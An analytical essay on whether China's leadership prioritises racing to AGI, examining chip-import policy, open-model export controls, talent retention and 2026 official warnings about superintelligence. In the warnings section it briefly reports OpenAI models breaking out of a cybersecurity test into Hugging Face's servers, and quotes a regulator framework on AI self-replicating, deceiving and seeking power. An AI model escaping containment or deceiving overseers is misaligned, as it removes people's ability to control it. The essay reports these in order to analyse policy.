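Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that data centres already above the limit have 90 days to get a licence to continue. The rule also applies when someone else uses the chips to train a model for a Chinese company. It exempts commercial recommender systems, which social media companies use to choose what people see, so it affects the development of new models more than it affects TikTok.

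The day before the rule took effect, Tencent told investors that its next Hunyuan model would probably take longer to train. It did not expect its cloud revenue to suffer, because WorkBuddy and its other model services could all run on Chinese chips. This supports the believers' explanation of the shortage. When the controls tighten, Chinese companies can keep serving customers, but training suffers because very large clusters matter most there.

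If Chinese chips are good enough for its customers, Tencent can move those customers off its remaining Nvidia chips and use the Nvidia chips for training. A company that put AGI first would do this quickly, even if WorkBuddy became slower or more expensive to run. In November, Tencent promised investors only that the cloud business would be safe.

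## Chip imports, open models and licensing as tests of priority

American export controls explain much of China's chip shortage, but Beijing is responsible for part of it. Washington had agreed to let Chinese companies buy Nvidia's H200 chips, and the companies wanted them, but Beijing would not allow large-scale imports. In November 2026 about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. That is enough for six clusters of 100,000 chips, a size that nobody in China was building in 2025.

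Most of China's AI policy would make sense whether the government wanted AGI or just better factories. But rapid progress towards AGI sometimes conflicts with another aim, such as self-sufficiency in chips, and the government's choice then shows which it ranks higher.

In February 2026 Chan used this reasoning to ask whether Beijing was secretly racing to build AGI. He argued that a government in such a race would import as many H200s as it could and shift its policy towards closed models to protect its advantage. He also looked for signs that Beijing was taking over private data centres to centralise computing power. He found none of these things, and wrote that a sudden change in any of them would deserve attention. Chatbot licensing is a fourth test, because it requires the government to trade off speed against censorship. By December 2026 only the policy on open models had clearly changed,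 and the H200 decision was the best evidence that Beijing puts something else ahead of AGI.

### Licensing chatbots

Baidu presented its chatbot, Ernie Bot, on 16 March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT appeared. Most people in China couldn't use it freely until 31 August, when Baidu opened it to the public after regulators had approved it. The government's interim rules on generative AI had taken effect on 15 August. A government in a race might have let Baidu release the chatbot first and correct its political answers later. Because of the wait, Baidu missed out on users and on many conversations that its engineers could have used to find where the model failed.

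But the rules cover services for the public in China and exempt research that a company keeps in-house, so Baidu could keep training better models while it waited. American companies also hold models back. Ding and Anderson note in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Anthropic has restricted its Mythos Preview model to selected organisations. That restriction does not imply that Anthropic has lost interest in AGI.

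Censorship predictably came first, because the Party puts control of political speech above almost everything, including projects it is certainly committed to. Baidu's wait therefore shows very little about where AGI ranks among Beijing's other aims.

The rules haven't stopped Chinese companies from making good models either. Kristy Loke writes in Asia Society's account of the 2026 World AI Conference that the State Council told regulators to apply the rules lightly when they were introduced. DeepSeek-V3, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 were all released while the rules were in force. The licensing system was still in place in late 2026, and in early November China's planning ministry said it was speeding up new safety standards and ethical guidelines for developers. A requirement to get permission before training a model, which the 2023 rules don't include, would be a much better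 test because it would slow research directly.

### Open models

When a company publishes a model's weights, the trained numbers that determine how it responds, anyone can run the model, including American rivals. In February Chan pointed to heavy official promotion of open models. Xi Jinping added his own support in July, in his first keynote at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, where he made openness central to his account of what China wants from AI. Loke thinks Xi was implicitly rejecting the idea of an arms race in which a lead of a few months decides everything.

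Laboratory leaders at the conference told Alvin Wang Graylin, another Asia Society contributor, that nobody in government was pressing them to close their models. Yet Reuters and the Financial Times reported that month that the authorities were considering export controls on advanced models. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* (2026) describes closed-door talks since June, led by the Commerce Ministry and involving Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu. The options ranged from light registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China. Graylin suggested that the laboratories might not know about the policy, officials might disagree about it, or the planned restriction might be narrower than a general move to closed models.

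The third explanation looks best now. On 16 October the Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology published a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's list of export bans and restrictions. (This is the proposal that the US-China Commission's bulletin reported in November.) Under the draft, a company would need a licence to export the core technology of a large model, including its weights, if the model passed any one of three thresholds:

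- its training took at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets;
- it ranks in the world's top ten on a measure such as performance, usage, safety or training efficiency.

ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) uses estimates from the research group Epoch AI to show which models this would affect. The largest Chinese training runs had used about a fifth of the first threshold. Four Chinese models, including Kimi K3, had passed the second. Many more soon will, since Alibaba said in September that it planned models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters (The Straits Times, *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*, 2026). The third threshold is the vaguest, because the ministries don't name a ranking.

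The proposed controls have generous exemptions, starting with technology that a company has already made public. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that foreigners could still use the models through an application programming interface (API), which connects them to a model running on the company's own computers. According to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, a Commerce Ministry spokesperson also promised automatic licences for open-source development, so that companies could export once they had registered.

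Registration became compulsory on the day the draft export controls came out. Six days later, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them overseas, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026). The consultation on the controls closed on 15 November, and on 3 December Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described them as a proposal.

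Since Chan wrote, policy has therefore moved from promoting open models to promoting them under supervision. In November Alibaba presented its latest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. Ding and Anderson report this as part of a wider response to the draft, in which Tencent and Moonshot reduced their new models' ability to attack computer systems. But the draft may not have caused Alibaba's decision, because laboratory leaders had told Graylin in July that the company was closing some models for business reasons.

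The change is poor evidence of a race to AGI. The same draft covers 12 solar technologies and five biomedical ones, which suggests officials want to protect industries where China has become competitive. Chinese researchers had already been pressing for this. According to Sinica, they called management of the export list "weak" now that China leads in some technologies, and proposed tests modelled on American controls. Officials would also be unlikely to promise automatic licences for publishing AI systems if they were trying to keep a decisive one from the United States.

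A believer could argue from the first threshold, which no Chinese model has reached, that officials expect far more powerful models. But the number matches one in a 2023 American executive order, and ChinaTalk notes that the ministry said it had looked at international practice. The rules would also let the ministry refuse a licence for a particular model, which is more important. If it refused one for a leading model that poses no obvious cyber risk, that would be much better evidence for the believers than the draft is.

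Chan's original inference from openness is also weaker than it looks, because open weights suit a country that is behind. ChinaTalk calls openness the "secret sauce" of Chinese companies as fast followers because it won them trust and users around the world, though it cost them revenue. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* adds that sharing models let Chinese laboratories build on each other's work when chips were scarce. A follower that publishes a model gives the leader little that it doesn't already have. Beijing could therefore strongly want to reach AGI first and still encourage open models until China took the lead. The real test would be whether Beijing let a Chinese company give away a model that was clearly ahead of every American one.

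### Keeping people in China

Beijing has also tried to stop AI staff and start-ups from leaving. Early in 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told leading AI founders and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. The officials worried that the travellers might reveal confidential information, or that the Americans might detain them and use them as bargaining chips.

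The best-documented case since then is Manus, a Chinese start-up that makes AI agents. Manus moved staff and operations to Singapore, and in December 2025 Meta agreed to buy it. ChinaTalk reports that the Chinese authorities then carried out a security review and had the deal reversed. New rules in June 2026 barred companies in sensitive sectors from transferring staff abroad without approval, according to The Jerusalem Post. Since October, companies have also had to register before control of a listed technology passes to a foreign owner.

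A government racing to AGI would do all this, because so few people can train the best models. But China had already restricted exports of its methods for processing rare earths and making magnets and battery materials, which have nothing to do with AGI. Beijing keeps expertise at home in any technology it values. A race would also give it reason to gather the best researchers in one place, which a ban on trips to California doesn't do.

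### Centralised computing

A government with too few chips has good reason to pool them. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* estimated that by the end of 2025 China would have 4.6 million AI chips and the United States 14.3 million, and argued that China's ability to bring enough of its chips together matters more than the total. Five per cent of China's total would be 230,000 chips. China's chips vary considerably in quality, but Beijing could probably have assembled one very large cluster if it had been willing to take the chips from their owners.

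The state's main programme for pooling computing power is the Nationwide Integrated Compute Network (全国一体化算力网络). According to Chan, Liu Liehong, head of the National Data Administration, described it in *Qiushi* as a long-term project to make better use of data centres scattered around the country. It accompanies "Eastern Data, Western Computing", under which China is building data centres in inland provinces. The network should make it easier for a company in Shanghai to rent idle machines in a province such as Guizhou.

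That is useful for many small, separate jobs, such as answering customers' questions, but much less so for training one very large model, which needs its chips close together. Even the modest version is proving difficult. Sinolytics, a consultancy that specialises in China, calls the blueprint ambitious but finds that technical hurdles and inefficient institutions are hindering it.

In February Chan saw no sign that Beijing was taking data centres from Alibaba or Tencent, and no public report of it had appeared by December. The two companies were still deciding for themselves how to use their chips, as Tencent's shift towards outside customers in the autumn shows.

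The state has a growing role in deciding who gets newly made chips. Paul Triolo, also writing for the Asia Society, expects SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, to expand its advanced production in Shanghai and the government to help allocate the capacity among Huawei and other designers. Huawei's new Atlas 950 SuperPoD links up to 8,192 chips so that they behave more like a single computer. Triolo thinks its first users will probably be Huawei itself, state-backed cloud companies, telecoms operators and state-owned enterprises. Beijing may not be withholding these machines from the independent laboratories, which prefer Nvidia chips when they can get them. But if it were in a hurry to reach AGI, it would want the country's biggest domestically made computers to go to the developers of the best models.

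Washington hasn't taken over any data centres either, yet American companies are racing to build AGI. That is a good reason not to treat centralisation as a requirement for a race, and several well-equipped competitors may reach AGI sooner than a state monopoly would. The argument applies less well to China, because America's 14.3 million chips are enough to supply several companies, while China's 4.6 million may not be. The indicator, unchanged since February, still counts against an urgent, state-run project, but it is weak evidence on whether Beijing is relying on private companies to build AGI.

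### The H200

The H200 is no longer Nvidia's best chip, but it was useful to China for training because Chinese chips had yet to match it. Washington barred its export to China until December 2025, when Donald Trump said Nvidia could sell it to approved Chinese customers. In January 2026 the US Commerce Department began reviewing applications case by case. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the terms, including a 25% tariff and a cap on China's purchases at half the quantity bought by American customers.

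Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Each could buy up to 100,000 chips, according to James (2026), *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Together, they could buy up to a million.

Beijing let in very few Nvidia H200 chips. Deliveries were still negligible in mid-July, according to Li's *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (2026). That month Chinese officials told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get permission to buy limited quantities for training, according to CNA, citing The Information. Total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000 chips. By 19 August ByteDance and Tencent had received about 10,000 each, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). James reports that most of each company's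 allowance had to stay outside the mainland.

By the end of October, the shortage had pushed the asking price of a server with eight H200s in mainland China above 6 million yuan ($900,000), about three times the price a year earlier. Beijing could have relieved the shortage by approving the chips waiting in Hong Kong.

Officials considered AI progress when they rationed the chips. They approved H200s for training and wanted companies to prioritise Chinese chips for inference, the everyday running of finished models. A government that put AGI first would divide a limited supply in the same way, which supports the believers, but the supply was limited only because Beijing had restricted it.

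The believers' best reply is that refusing foreign chips may help China reach AGI in the long run. Washington had already cut off the H200 once and could do so again. If Chinese developers came to depend on it, Huawei would have fewer customers and less help improving its software. *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, from Georgetown's Emerging Technology Observatory, presents the Chinese debate as a choice between faster progress now and independence later. A government could prefer independence because it wants AGI and doesn't trust its rival to keep supplying the chips.

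This reply works only if AGI is some way off. Graylin cites projections in the US Congress that China will be able to make an H200 equivalent in 2028. Officials who expected AGI in 2027 or 2028, and thought the winner would dominate, would be giving up chips in the years that mattered, in exchange for a stronger industry afterwards. The same choice would be sensible if they expected AGI in 2040.

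China may not have needed to keep the H200 out to protect Huawei, either. Huawei was already rationing its best chips among its customers, so it could probably have sold everything it made in 2026 even if the imports had arrived. Its worry would have been that Chinese engineers would keep writing software for Nvidia chips. That is a real drawback, but a government in a hurry to build AGI would have accepted it.

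Renting chips abroad also reduced the harm that Beijing's refusal did to Chinese companies. Graylin reports that the most advanced training still relied largely on newer Nvidia hardware that Chinese companies used through partners abroad. They mostly had to rent it because American rules set a presumption against exporting AI chips to Chinese-owned data centres in other countries, as the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) explains. While companies could rent chips abroad, Beijing could protect its chip industry without stopping China's best laboratories from training advanced models.

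Gary Marcus, a critic of language models, raised a different possibility soon after Trump's announcement. In *Has the Chinese government figured out the fact that GPUs ≠ AGI?*, he asked whether Beijing had realised that more chips would not produce AGI. If so, officials could want AGI and still see little point in buying H200s. Some prominent Chinese scientists think larger language models are not enough for AGI. But officials let companies buy H200s specifically for training, which suggests they thought the chips would help build better models, even though they didn't want very many of them.

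The H200 indicator is therefore stronger than the others. It is good evidence that Beijing was not acting in 2026 as if AGI were two or three years away and the first to build it would win. It does not show that Beijing is indifferent to AGI, or that it would mind coming second.

Imports rose a little after February, from almost nothing to about 10,000 chips for each of several companies, before supply stopped. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping its licensed H200-generation products to China, but gave no reason. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at CSET, said China had already been refusing most deliveries, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

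Two days later, the American restriction on renting chips abroad took effect. This makes Beijing's choice harder, because keeping the H200s out may now leave Chinese laboratories with nowhere to train their largest models. If Beijing admitted the stock in Hong Kong and sent most of it to a few laboratories, that would be the clearest shift towards AGI since Chan drew up his list. If it kept refusing the chips, the believers could no longer argue that Chinese laboratories had enough good chips abroad.

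## Official warnings about superintelligence in 2026

Beijing's refusal of the H200s suggests that it wasn't expecting AGI within two or three years. Yet in the same year senior officials and Party publications warned that people might lose control of AI, and in November *Qiushi* published its warning about an "intelligence explosion". Believers take these statements as a sign that China's leaders expect superintelligence, since they wouldn't fear something they thought impossible. But some of the statements carry much more authority than others, and some are about how hostile people could use AI that already exists.

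### The cyberspace regulator's framework

The Cyberspace Administration of China, which polices the internet and approves chatbots, updates its "AI Safety Governance Framework" every year. The 2025 version, which Mint quotes, contains one of the most explicit official passages. The regulator wrote that AI may in future undergo "sudden, unexpected leaps in intelligence", and that it might then acquire outside resources by itself, copy itself and become self-aware, which could drive it to "seek external power and pose risks of competing with humanity for control".

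A machine that could compete with humanity for control would be close to superintelligence, whatever the regulator called it. So by 2025 at least one national agency thought such a machine possible enough to mention in a policy document. But the framework ranks well below a speech by Xi or a State Council opinion, and the passage gives no timeline beyond "in the future".

In the next version, published on 14 September 2026, the regulator described current AI as increasingly able to carry out tasks for people, interact with the physical world and deceive. Deception matters most here, because people can't easily control a system that misleads them about what it is doing. But a regulator could worry about all three only because they make fraud and accidents more likely.

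After the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July, Graylin wrote in Asia Society's account that the authorities were still concerned mainly with whether AI-generated content followed state rules and avoided sensitive topics. People close to the regulators told him that "safety" in practice meant security and control of information. Chinese uses one word, *anquan* (安全), for both safety and security. He concluded that American proposals about loss of control were unlikely to get far in Beijing. The framework is therefore good evidence that the idea has reached Chinese regulators, but not that they treat it as urgent.

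### Xi on human control

Xi's statement is the most authoritative of the year. Opening the Shanghai conference on 17 July 2026, he said, "We should ensure that AI is always under human control." He had told the Politburo in April 2025 that AI brought unprecedented risks, but he did not名 specify control or any other risk then. He also asked in Shanghai how people should live alongside machines once machines begin to think. A leading AI safety researcher joked to Triolo that Xi's remarks on safety "could have been written by me".

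Believers can fairly point out that a leader who saw AI only as better factory software would have no need to talk about thinking machines. But "human control" is a broad phrase. It could mean that an officer must approve a missile launch, or that a factory robot needs an off switch, and Xi didn't mention superintelligence in the passages that Chinese media have quoted most. He then said that countries should "jointly oppose overstretching the national security concept", which Mint interprets as a criticism of American chip controls. He also compared AI to a *qianlima* (千里马), a legendary horse that can gallop a thousand *li* (about 500 kilometres) in a day, and wanted it to run both fast and steadily.

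*Qiushi*'s website published two quite different explanations of the speech within a week. The first, an unsigned commentary of 19 July, is based on the speech's line about the horse and says that steadiness without speed is stagnation. It lists the risks as biased algorithms, filter bubbles, misuse of personal data and a widening gap between rich and poor countries, and does not mention any worry about machines taking over.

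The second, published on 24 July under the name Zhong Yan, is almost entirely on this subject. By then OpenAI had disclosed that its models had broken out of a cybersecurity test and into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. "What humanity has long worried about has finally happened," Zhong began. He retold the philosopher Nick Bostrom's story of an AI that ruins the planet because its only goal is to make as many paper clips as possible. He concluded that more and more people regard loss of control as a real risk.

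Zhong's evidence came almost entirely from the West. He cited Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance that people will completely lose control of AI, and Elon Musk's prediction that AI may surpass human intelligence by 2030. He also cited Yann LeCun, who thinks such fears are exaggerated. He cited no Chinese forecast and made none himself. The essay shows that a Party website was willing to explain and broadly accept the Western argument, but not that anyone in Beijing had reached the same conclusion independently.

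Zhong also had an obvious political use for the argument. His title is a question about who should take the blame if AI runs out of control, and he blames the United States, where he says a market-led approach and too little attention to safety are very likely to cause that outcome. He faults the European Union for regulating so strictly that it harms innovation. He says the right response to the danger is "by no means" to refuse to develop or use AI. He calls for guardrails on the most capable models, clear limits on what AI agents may decide, and records of what the agents do.

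English-language state media tied Xi's speech even more closely to China's development plans. Global Times' *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* opens with his question about thinking machines, but soon turns to China's AI patents and the use of AI by more than 30% of larger manufacturers.

### Chen Yixin's article

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, runs China's main civilian intelligence agency. His article of 13 September appeared the day after Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower AI development, so many foreign readers encountered it as part of a debate about AI escaping human control. NDTV Profit's *China Spy Chief Warns Of AI Risks As Anthropic CEO Urges Brakes* found no sign that Chen had coordinated the timing, and he didn't mention Amodei's proposal.

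Chen mostly feared what people would do with AI. He wrote in *China Cyberspace*, a magazine managed by the cyberspace regulator, that adversaries' abuse of AI could "directly threaten China's political security, institutional security and ideological security". The Party uses "political security" to mean, first of all, that it stays in power. He expected "hostile forces" to wage "public-opinion wars" with deepfakes, invented rumours and automated accounts. He also warned that foreign spies could use AI to collect and sort secrets, and that AI was getting better at finding flaws in computer systems and writing the software to exploit them.

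Catherine Thorbecke points out in *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (The Straits Times, 2026) that Chen doesn't mention human extinction. Thorbecke thinks Beijing's more immediate fear is that people will use AI to tear society apart. Puel's *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* ("Xi's great fear of AI", 2026) likewise treats China's AI race as inseparable from the need to preserve the Party's control.

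The unnamed American official told the Los Angeles Times that Chen's article accurately reflects private thinking in Xi's government. If so, the government is thinking mainly about political stability and foreign enemies. Everything Chen wrote about these concerns could also apply to the AI systems already on sale in 2026.

The article gives believers more support on rivalry. Chen called AI the "core engine of a new round of technological revolution", and warned that leading countries might monopolise technical standards and shut others out of closed systems. He plainly thought falling behind would be harmful, but the harms he described come from depending on another country's technology, which China has already experienced with semiconductors. He didn't suggest that the leader could never be caught.

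The day after Chen's article appeared, a foreign ministry spokesman called American appeals for a slowdown "fearmongering" and part of a Cold War playbook for holding back a rival. The ministry objected to who was raising the alarm and to the slowdown they wanted, but it could hardly deny that there was any danger, since Xi himself had said that AI must stay under human control.

### Two names for one dialogue

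Trump and Xi met in Washington later that month, and on 25 September the United States announced regular talks on AI, which it called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". According to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) and Reuters, the United States said both sides had agreed to the term, while Beijing said it valued Washington's use of it. But the Chinese statement of 26 September called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

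Beijing's own statement used a plainer name than "superintelligence", which slightly favours the skeptics because it suggests that the government didn't want to commit itself to the idea. Using the word would have given believers a high-ranking text that contained it. But governments often avoid each other's slogans, so Beijing might have avoided this one even if the leadership privately expected superintelligence by 2030. Its politeness about the American name also shows that it wasn't trying to prevent discussion of the subject.

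### *Qiushi* and the "intelligence explosion"

The strongest warning came about seven weeks later, on 16 November. According to jacquesthibs, *Qiushi* said that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. The warning about survival goes well beyond anything in Chen's article or the quoted parts of Xi's speech.

The key term is *zhineng baofa* (智能爆发). *Baofa* is an ordinary word for an eruption or outbreak, of a volcano, a war or an epidemic, whereas the literal word for an explosion is *baozha* (爆炸). Some Chinese readers therefore understand the phrase as a looser "intelligence burst", which could simply mean a period when AI improves very quickly. In English, "intelligence explosion" has a precise meaning. The mathematician I. J. Good used it in 1965 for what would follow if a machine could design machines better than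 itself, with each generation building a cleverer one.

The rest of the warning fits the stronger meaning better. Chatbots that improved quickly would threaten human survival only if they also became able to pursue their own aims against human resistance. So *Qiushi* was describing something like superintelligence under either translation. The translation matters more for whether *Qiushi* was also describing recursive self-improvement, the usual American reason for thinking a lead would be permanent. A "burst" doesn't require recursive self-improvement, and the warning doesn't show that the journal's editors share the American view.

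The evidence supports Sheehan's judgement that no outlet of *Qiushi*'s authority had used stronger language on existential risk. The regulator's framework had contained a similar warning, but Party officials look to *Qiushi* for guidance on how to think, while few people outside the technology industry read safety frameworks.

jacquesthibs notes that some readers may still take the article as only the journal's own view. Xi's July remarks can't be discounted that way, so they carry more authority, although the article's language is much stronger. The article also doesn't call for slowing down. If the leadership had decided that superintelligence was close and might kill everyone, it would naturally tell officials to proceed more carefully, and *Qiushi* would be an obvious place to prepare them for that instruction.

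The Party's theorists hadn't settled on a single view, either. In June *Red Flag Manuscript*, a sister journal of *Qiushi*, had published an essay by Yang Jianlei that said nearly the opposite of the November article. Yang wrote that AI was not a mysterious "digital life" and had no independent consciousness or values. He called it a new "production tool", in the Marxist sense of the things people work with. He treated panic about machines replacing people as a misunderstanding that could lead to strategic misjudgement. An analyst who quoted only one of the two articles could understate or exaggerate the Party's attention to superintelligence.

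The November language had still not become standard ten days later. On 26 November *Study Times*, the newspaper of the Central Party School, ran a front-page article on new threats to national security by Fu Xiaoqiang, head of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a research institute linked to the intelligence services. According to Hoje Macau's *Segurança Nacional* (2026), Fu named deepfakes, "cognitive manipulation" and biased algorithms as dangers of AI, and wrote that institutions were lagging behind technology. His main remedy was a national AI network that would combine data from many agencies and monitor threats in real time. Fu wanted officials to prepare for the worst, but the worst cases he described were chain reactions from a cyberattack, a false story or a broken supply chain.

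### The meeting in Shenzhen

*Qiushi* published its warning three days before Xi and Trump met again, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November. Diplomacy could explain the timing, since a government about to discuss AI safety has good reason to show that it takes the subject seriously, but it could also be a coincidence.

The meeting revealed little about what Xi believes. The next day Trump, who said superintelligence "may be too super", told reporters that the two leaders had agreed to "do some joint guardrails". Scott Bessent, his treasury secretary, said they had agreed that people should stay involved in military decisions. China's own record of the meeting is short and, as jacquesthibs notes, adds little detail. The point about military decisions closely matches Xi's July remarks on human control. But those remarks may not reflect a belief in superintelligence, because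 an army would want an officer in charge of even a drone far less intelligent than the officer.

### Does fear imply belief?

A sincere warning about superintelligence implies a belief that it is possible. The regulator's 2025 passage and the *Qiushi* article are therefore evidence against the claim that Beijing regards superintelligence as American science fiction. Xi's remarks are weaker evidence against that claim, and Chen's article is hardly evidence at all.

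These warnings don't show how soon officials expect superintelligence. People take precautions against unlikely and distant disasters when the damage would be great enough. An official who gave superintelligence a one-in-twenty chance of arriving by 2060 could sincerely have written the regulator's passage or the *Qiushi* warning as jacquesthibs describes it. Zeng Yi, who leads a Beijing institute for AI safety, told a forum in July that the risk of AI replacing humanity and driving it extinct "has always existed", according to 观察者网's *AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在* (2026), but that remark gives no date. Zeng is also a scholar and not an official, so his fear is evidence about Chinese scientists more than about the leadership.

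Fear of superintelligence is even weaker evidence of what someone wants to build. Some people who fear it want nobody to build it, while others want to build it first because they fear a rival's more than their own. A Chinese official could also want AGI but fear the superintelligence that might follow, given that Peng and Zeng describe different feelings about the two. Zeng works on brain-inspired AI while warning about extinction.

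The best evidence that alarm can push Beijing to build frontier AI comes from Anthropic's Mythos, which can find security flaws automatically. Mint reports that Beijing reacted with alarm when Anthropic released Mythos in 2026, and pushed Chinese companies to match it. Zhipu said in August that it had done so. Skeptics don't usually concede that the state urges companies towards the frontier as well as towards adoption, as it did here. But any government would want its own companies to be able to find the flaws in its power stations before a rival did, whether or not it expected AGI.

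Lack of fear doesn't imply lack of belief, either. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, is the most committed builder of AGI in China, yet the dangers of AGI apparently never came up in his four hours with investors. If fear were a good measure of belief, *Qiushi*'s editors would believe in AGI more than he does. Yao Shunyu at Tencent calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea".

Chinese engineers told Mint that an existential threat seemed distant, which skeptics could cite. But the engineers were judging danger largely by the models they had, and they put themselves months or more behind the Americans. Qian adds that Chinese researchers are less in the habit than Americans of evaluating how their work affects society, so some may not have looked for the danger. Asia Society found that loss of control was largely absent from the laboratories' priorities, although some Chinese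 safety institutions were paying it more attention.

Sheehan wrote for Carnegie in August 2024 that AI safety had risen on Beijing's list of priorities but remained tied up with geopolitical competition and technological progress. The 2026 statements fit that description. Officials talked about control more often and in stronger terms, usually while also criticizing American policy or promising to keep developing AI. The warnings could still be sincere, since a government can believe in a danger and also use it against a rival. But given these other motives, officials could issue more warnings without any change in what the leadership expects.

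Spending on safety is harder to explain as diplomacy, and the largest promise of it so far came from a company. Tang Jie's Touch High plan for Zhipu aims to build AI that can improve itself. In the plan, he also promises "extreme safety governance", including billions of dollars to understand how AI makes its decisions.

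## What counts as evidence of commitment

If Zhipu really spends billions of dollars on understanding how AI makes decisions, that will be better evidence of what Tang Jie believes than his warnings are, because he gives up almost nothing by issuing a warning. Scholars of international relations have studied how to judge intentions since the Cold War, when each side had to guess the other's plans without being able to trust what it said.

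### Signals and indices

The political scientist Robert Jervis distinguished signals from indices in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970). Snyder, in *Robert Jervis*, explains that a signal is a statement or gesture that a government can make "on the cheap", while an index is behaviour that a government can't fake, either because it would have to give up too much or because the behaviour is too much a part of what the government is. Vice-Premier Ding's promise to avoid unrestrained competition is a signal, since he could have made it whether or not China was racing. Beijing's refusal to let in Nvidia's H200 chips is an index, because it deprived Chinese companies of computing power they badly wanted.

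*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) describes two ways leaders who mean what they say can prove it. They can tie their hands, by committing so publicly that people at home will punish them for backing down, or they can sink costs, by paying for something up front, such as mobilising troops. Fearon was writing about governments, but companies do the same. Zhipu tied its hands when it announced how it would spend its new money, and Liang Wenfeng sank costs when he put his own fortune into DeepSeek. In Fearon's model nobody bluffs with either method, though he says the logic doesn't seem to hold in every real case.

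A high cost shows that someone is serious, but it may not show what they are serious about. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) adds two types of cost to Fearon's, including the "reducible" cost, which the sender pays now and can earn back later by following through. But Alibaba can earn back the cost of a data centre by renting it to shops and banks, even if it never follows through on AGI, so building one doesn't distinguish a company that believes in AGI from one that sells cloud storage.

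Quek also ran experiments on what people find credible. A low-cost signal generally persuaded them no more than a free one, unless the sender could recover the cost. The finding is about persuasion, but it is also a sensible rule for judging commitment. A ministry that funds a data centre with 1,024 chips has shown little more commitment to AGI than one that praises AGI in a speech.

Beijing probably wasn't trying to signal anything about AGI when it kept Nvidia's H200 chips out. A CSET brief on costly signals in AI notes that not all signals are intentional, and an unintended one is often better evidence because it wasn't designed to persuade anyone.

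The expected gains from AGI also make it harder to judge a government by what it gives up. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) asks how the United States could convince its rivals that it wouldn't use powerful AI to destroy them. It concludes that ordinary sacrifices might not be enough, because a government that expected overwhelming power could accept almost any loss to look harmless until it had that power. Likewise, if China's leaders expected AGI to make them dominant, they could afford to waste a great deal of money on seeming uninterested. Giving up chips would be much harder, because they would need chips to build AGI. The H200 decision is therefore better evidence than an equally expensive gesture that didn't involve chips, although it was less of a sacrifice than it looks because Chinese companies rented chips abroad.

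### Comparing the evidence

Most of the evidence about Chinese intentions consists of public statements, which are the easiest kind of evidence to produce. These include the Politburo's 2023 sentence, Eddie Wu's speech on superintelligence and most of the official warnings of 2026.

Statements to investors are slightly better evidence, because investors can check them later, but the speaker wants their money. Liang's insistence on putting research before revenue is more credible because it might have driven investors away. Tencent's forecast of lower capital spending from 2028 is what nervous shareholders want to hear, so it is weaker evidence for the skeptics than it first appears.

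Government plans bind officials only where they set targets that their superiors can measure, as AI Plus does for adoption. The five-year plan's clause on general AI sets no such target, so an official could satisfy it by holding a conference.

Spending is harder to fake, but it is evidence only of the spender's commitment, and companies do most of the spending on Chinese AI. The state's own spending has mostly had aims other than AGI. For example, Chan told Congress that AI for robots and other machines is a key target of China's new $138 billion national venture capital fund.

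Choices between competing aims are the rarest evidence of commitment and usually the best. DeepSeek's willingness to close its chatbot and Beijing's refusal of the H200s support opposite sides of the debate, but they don't conflict, because different people made the two choices. Believers have evidence that some companies are willing to make sacrifices for AGI, but little except statements to show that the leadership is. The skeptics' case about the leadership is based on at least one decision that required a sacrifice.

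### Who believes what

The table rates the public evidence that each group holds each of the four beliefs that make up "AGI-pilled". "Weak" means there is some evidence that the group holds the belief, but it is poor. "Conflicting" means there is reasonable evidence on both sides, and "missing" means there is almost no evidence either way.

| Actor | AGI is possible | It is near | First place is decisive | It deserves resources ahead of other goals |
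|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top leadership | Fairly strong | Conflicting | Weak | Weak (chips rank higher) |
| Ministries and regulators | Strong | Missing | Weak | Weak |
| Local governments | Weak | Missing | Missing | Weak |
| State-funded AGI institutes | Strong | Missing | Missing | Strong, but on small budgets |
| DeepSeek | Strong | Weak (two to ten years, said in 2024) | Weak | Strong |
| Zhipu, Moonshot, MiniMax | Strong | Weak | Missing | Conflicting |
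| Large internet companies | Strong | Conflicting | Weak | Conflicting |
| Investors | Weak | Missing | Missing | Conflicting |
| Armed forces | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing |

No one has a strong entry in the column for believing that reaching AGI first is decisive, which is the belief that would give China a reason to race. The armed forces' row is empty because China keeps most of its military planning secret, so the gap supports neither the believers nor the skeptics.

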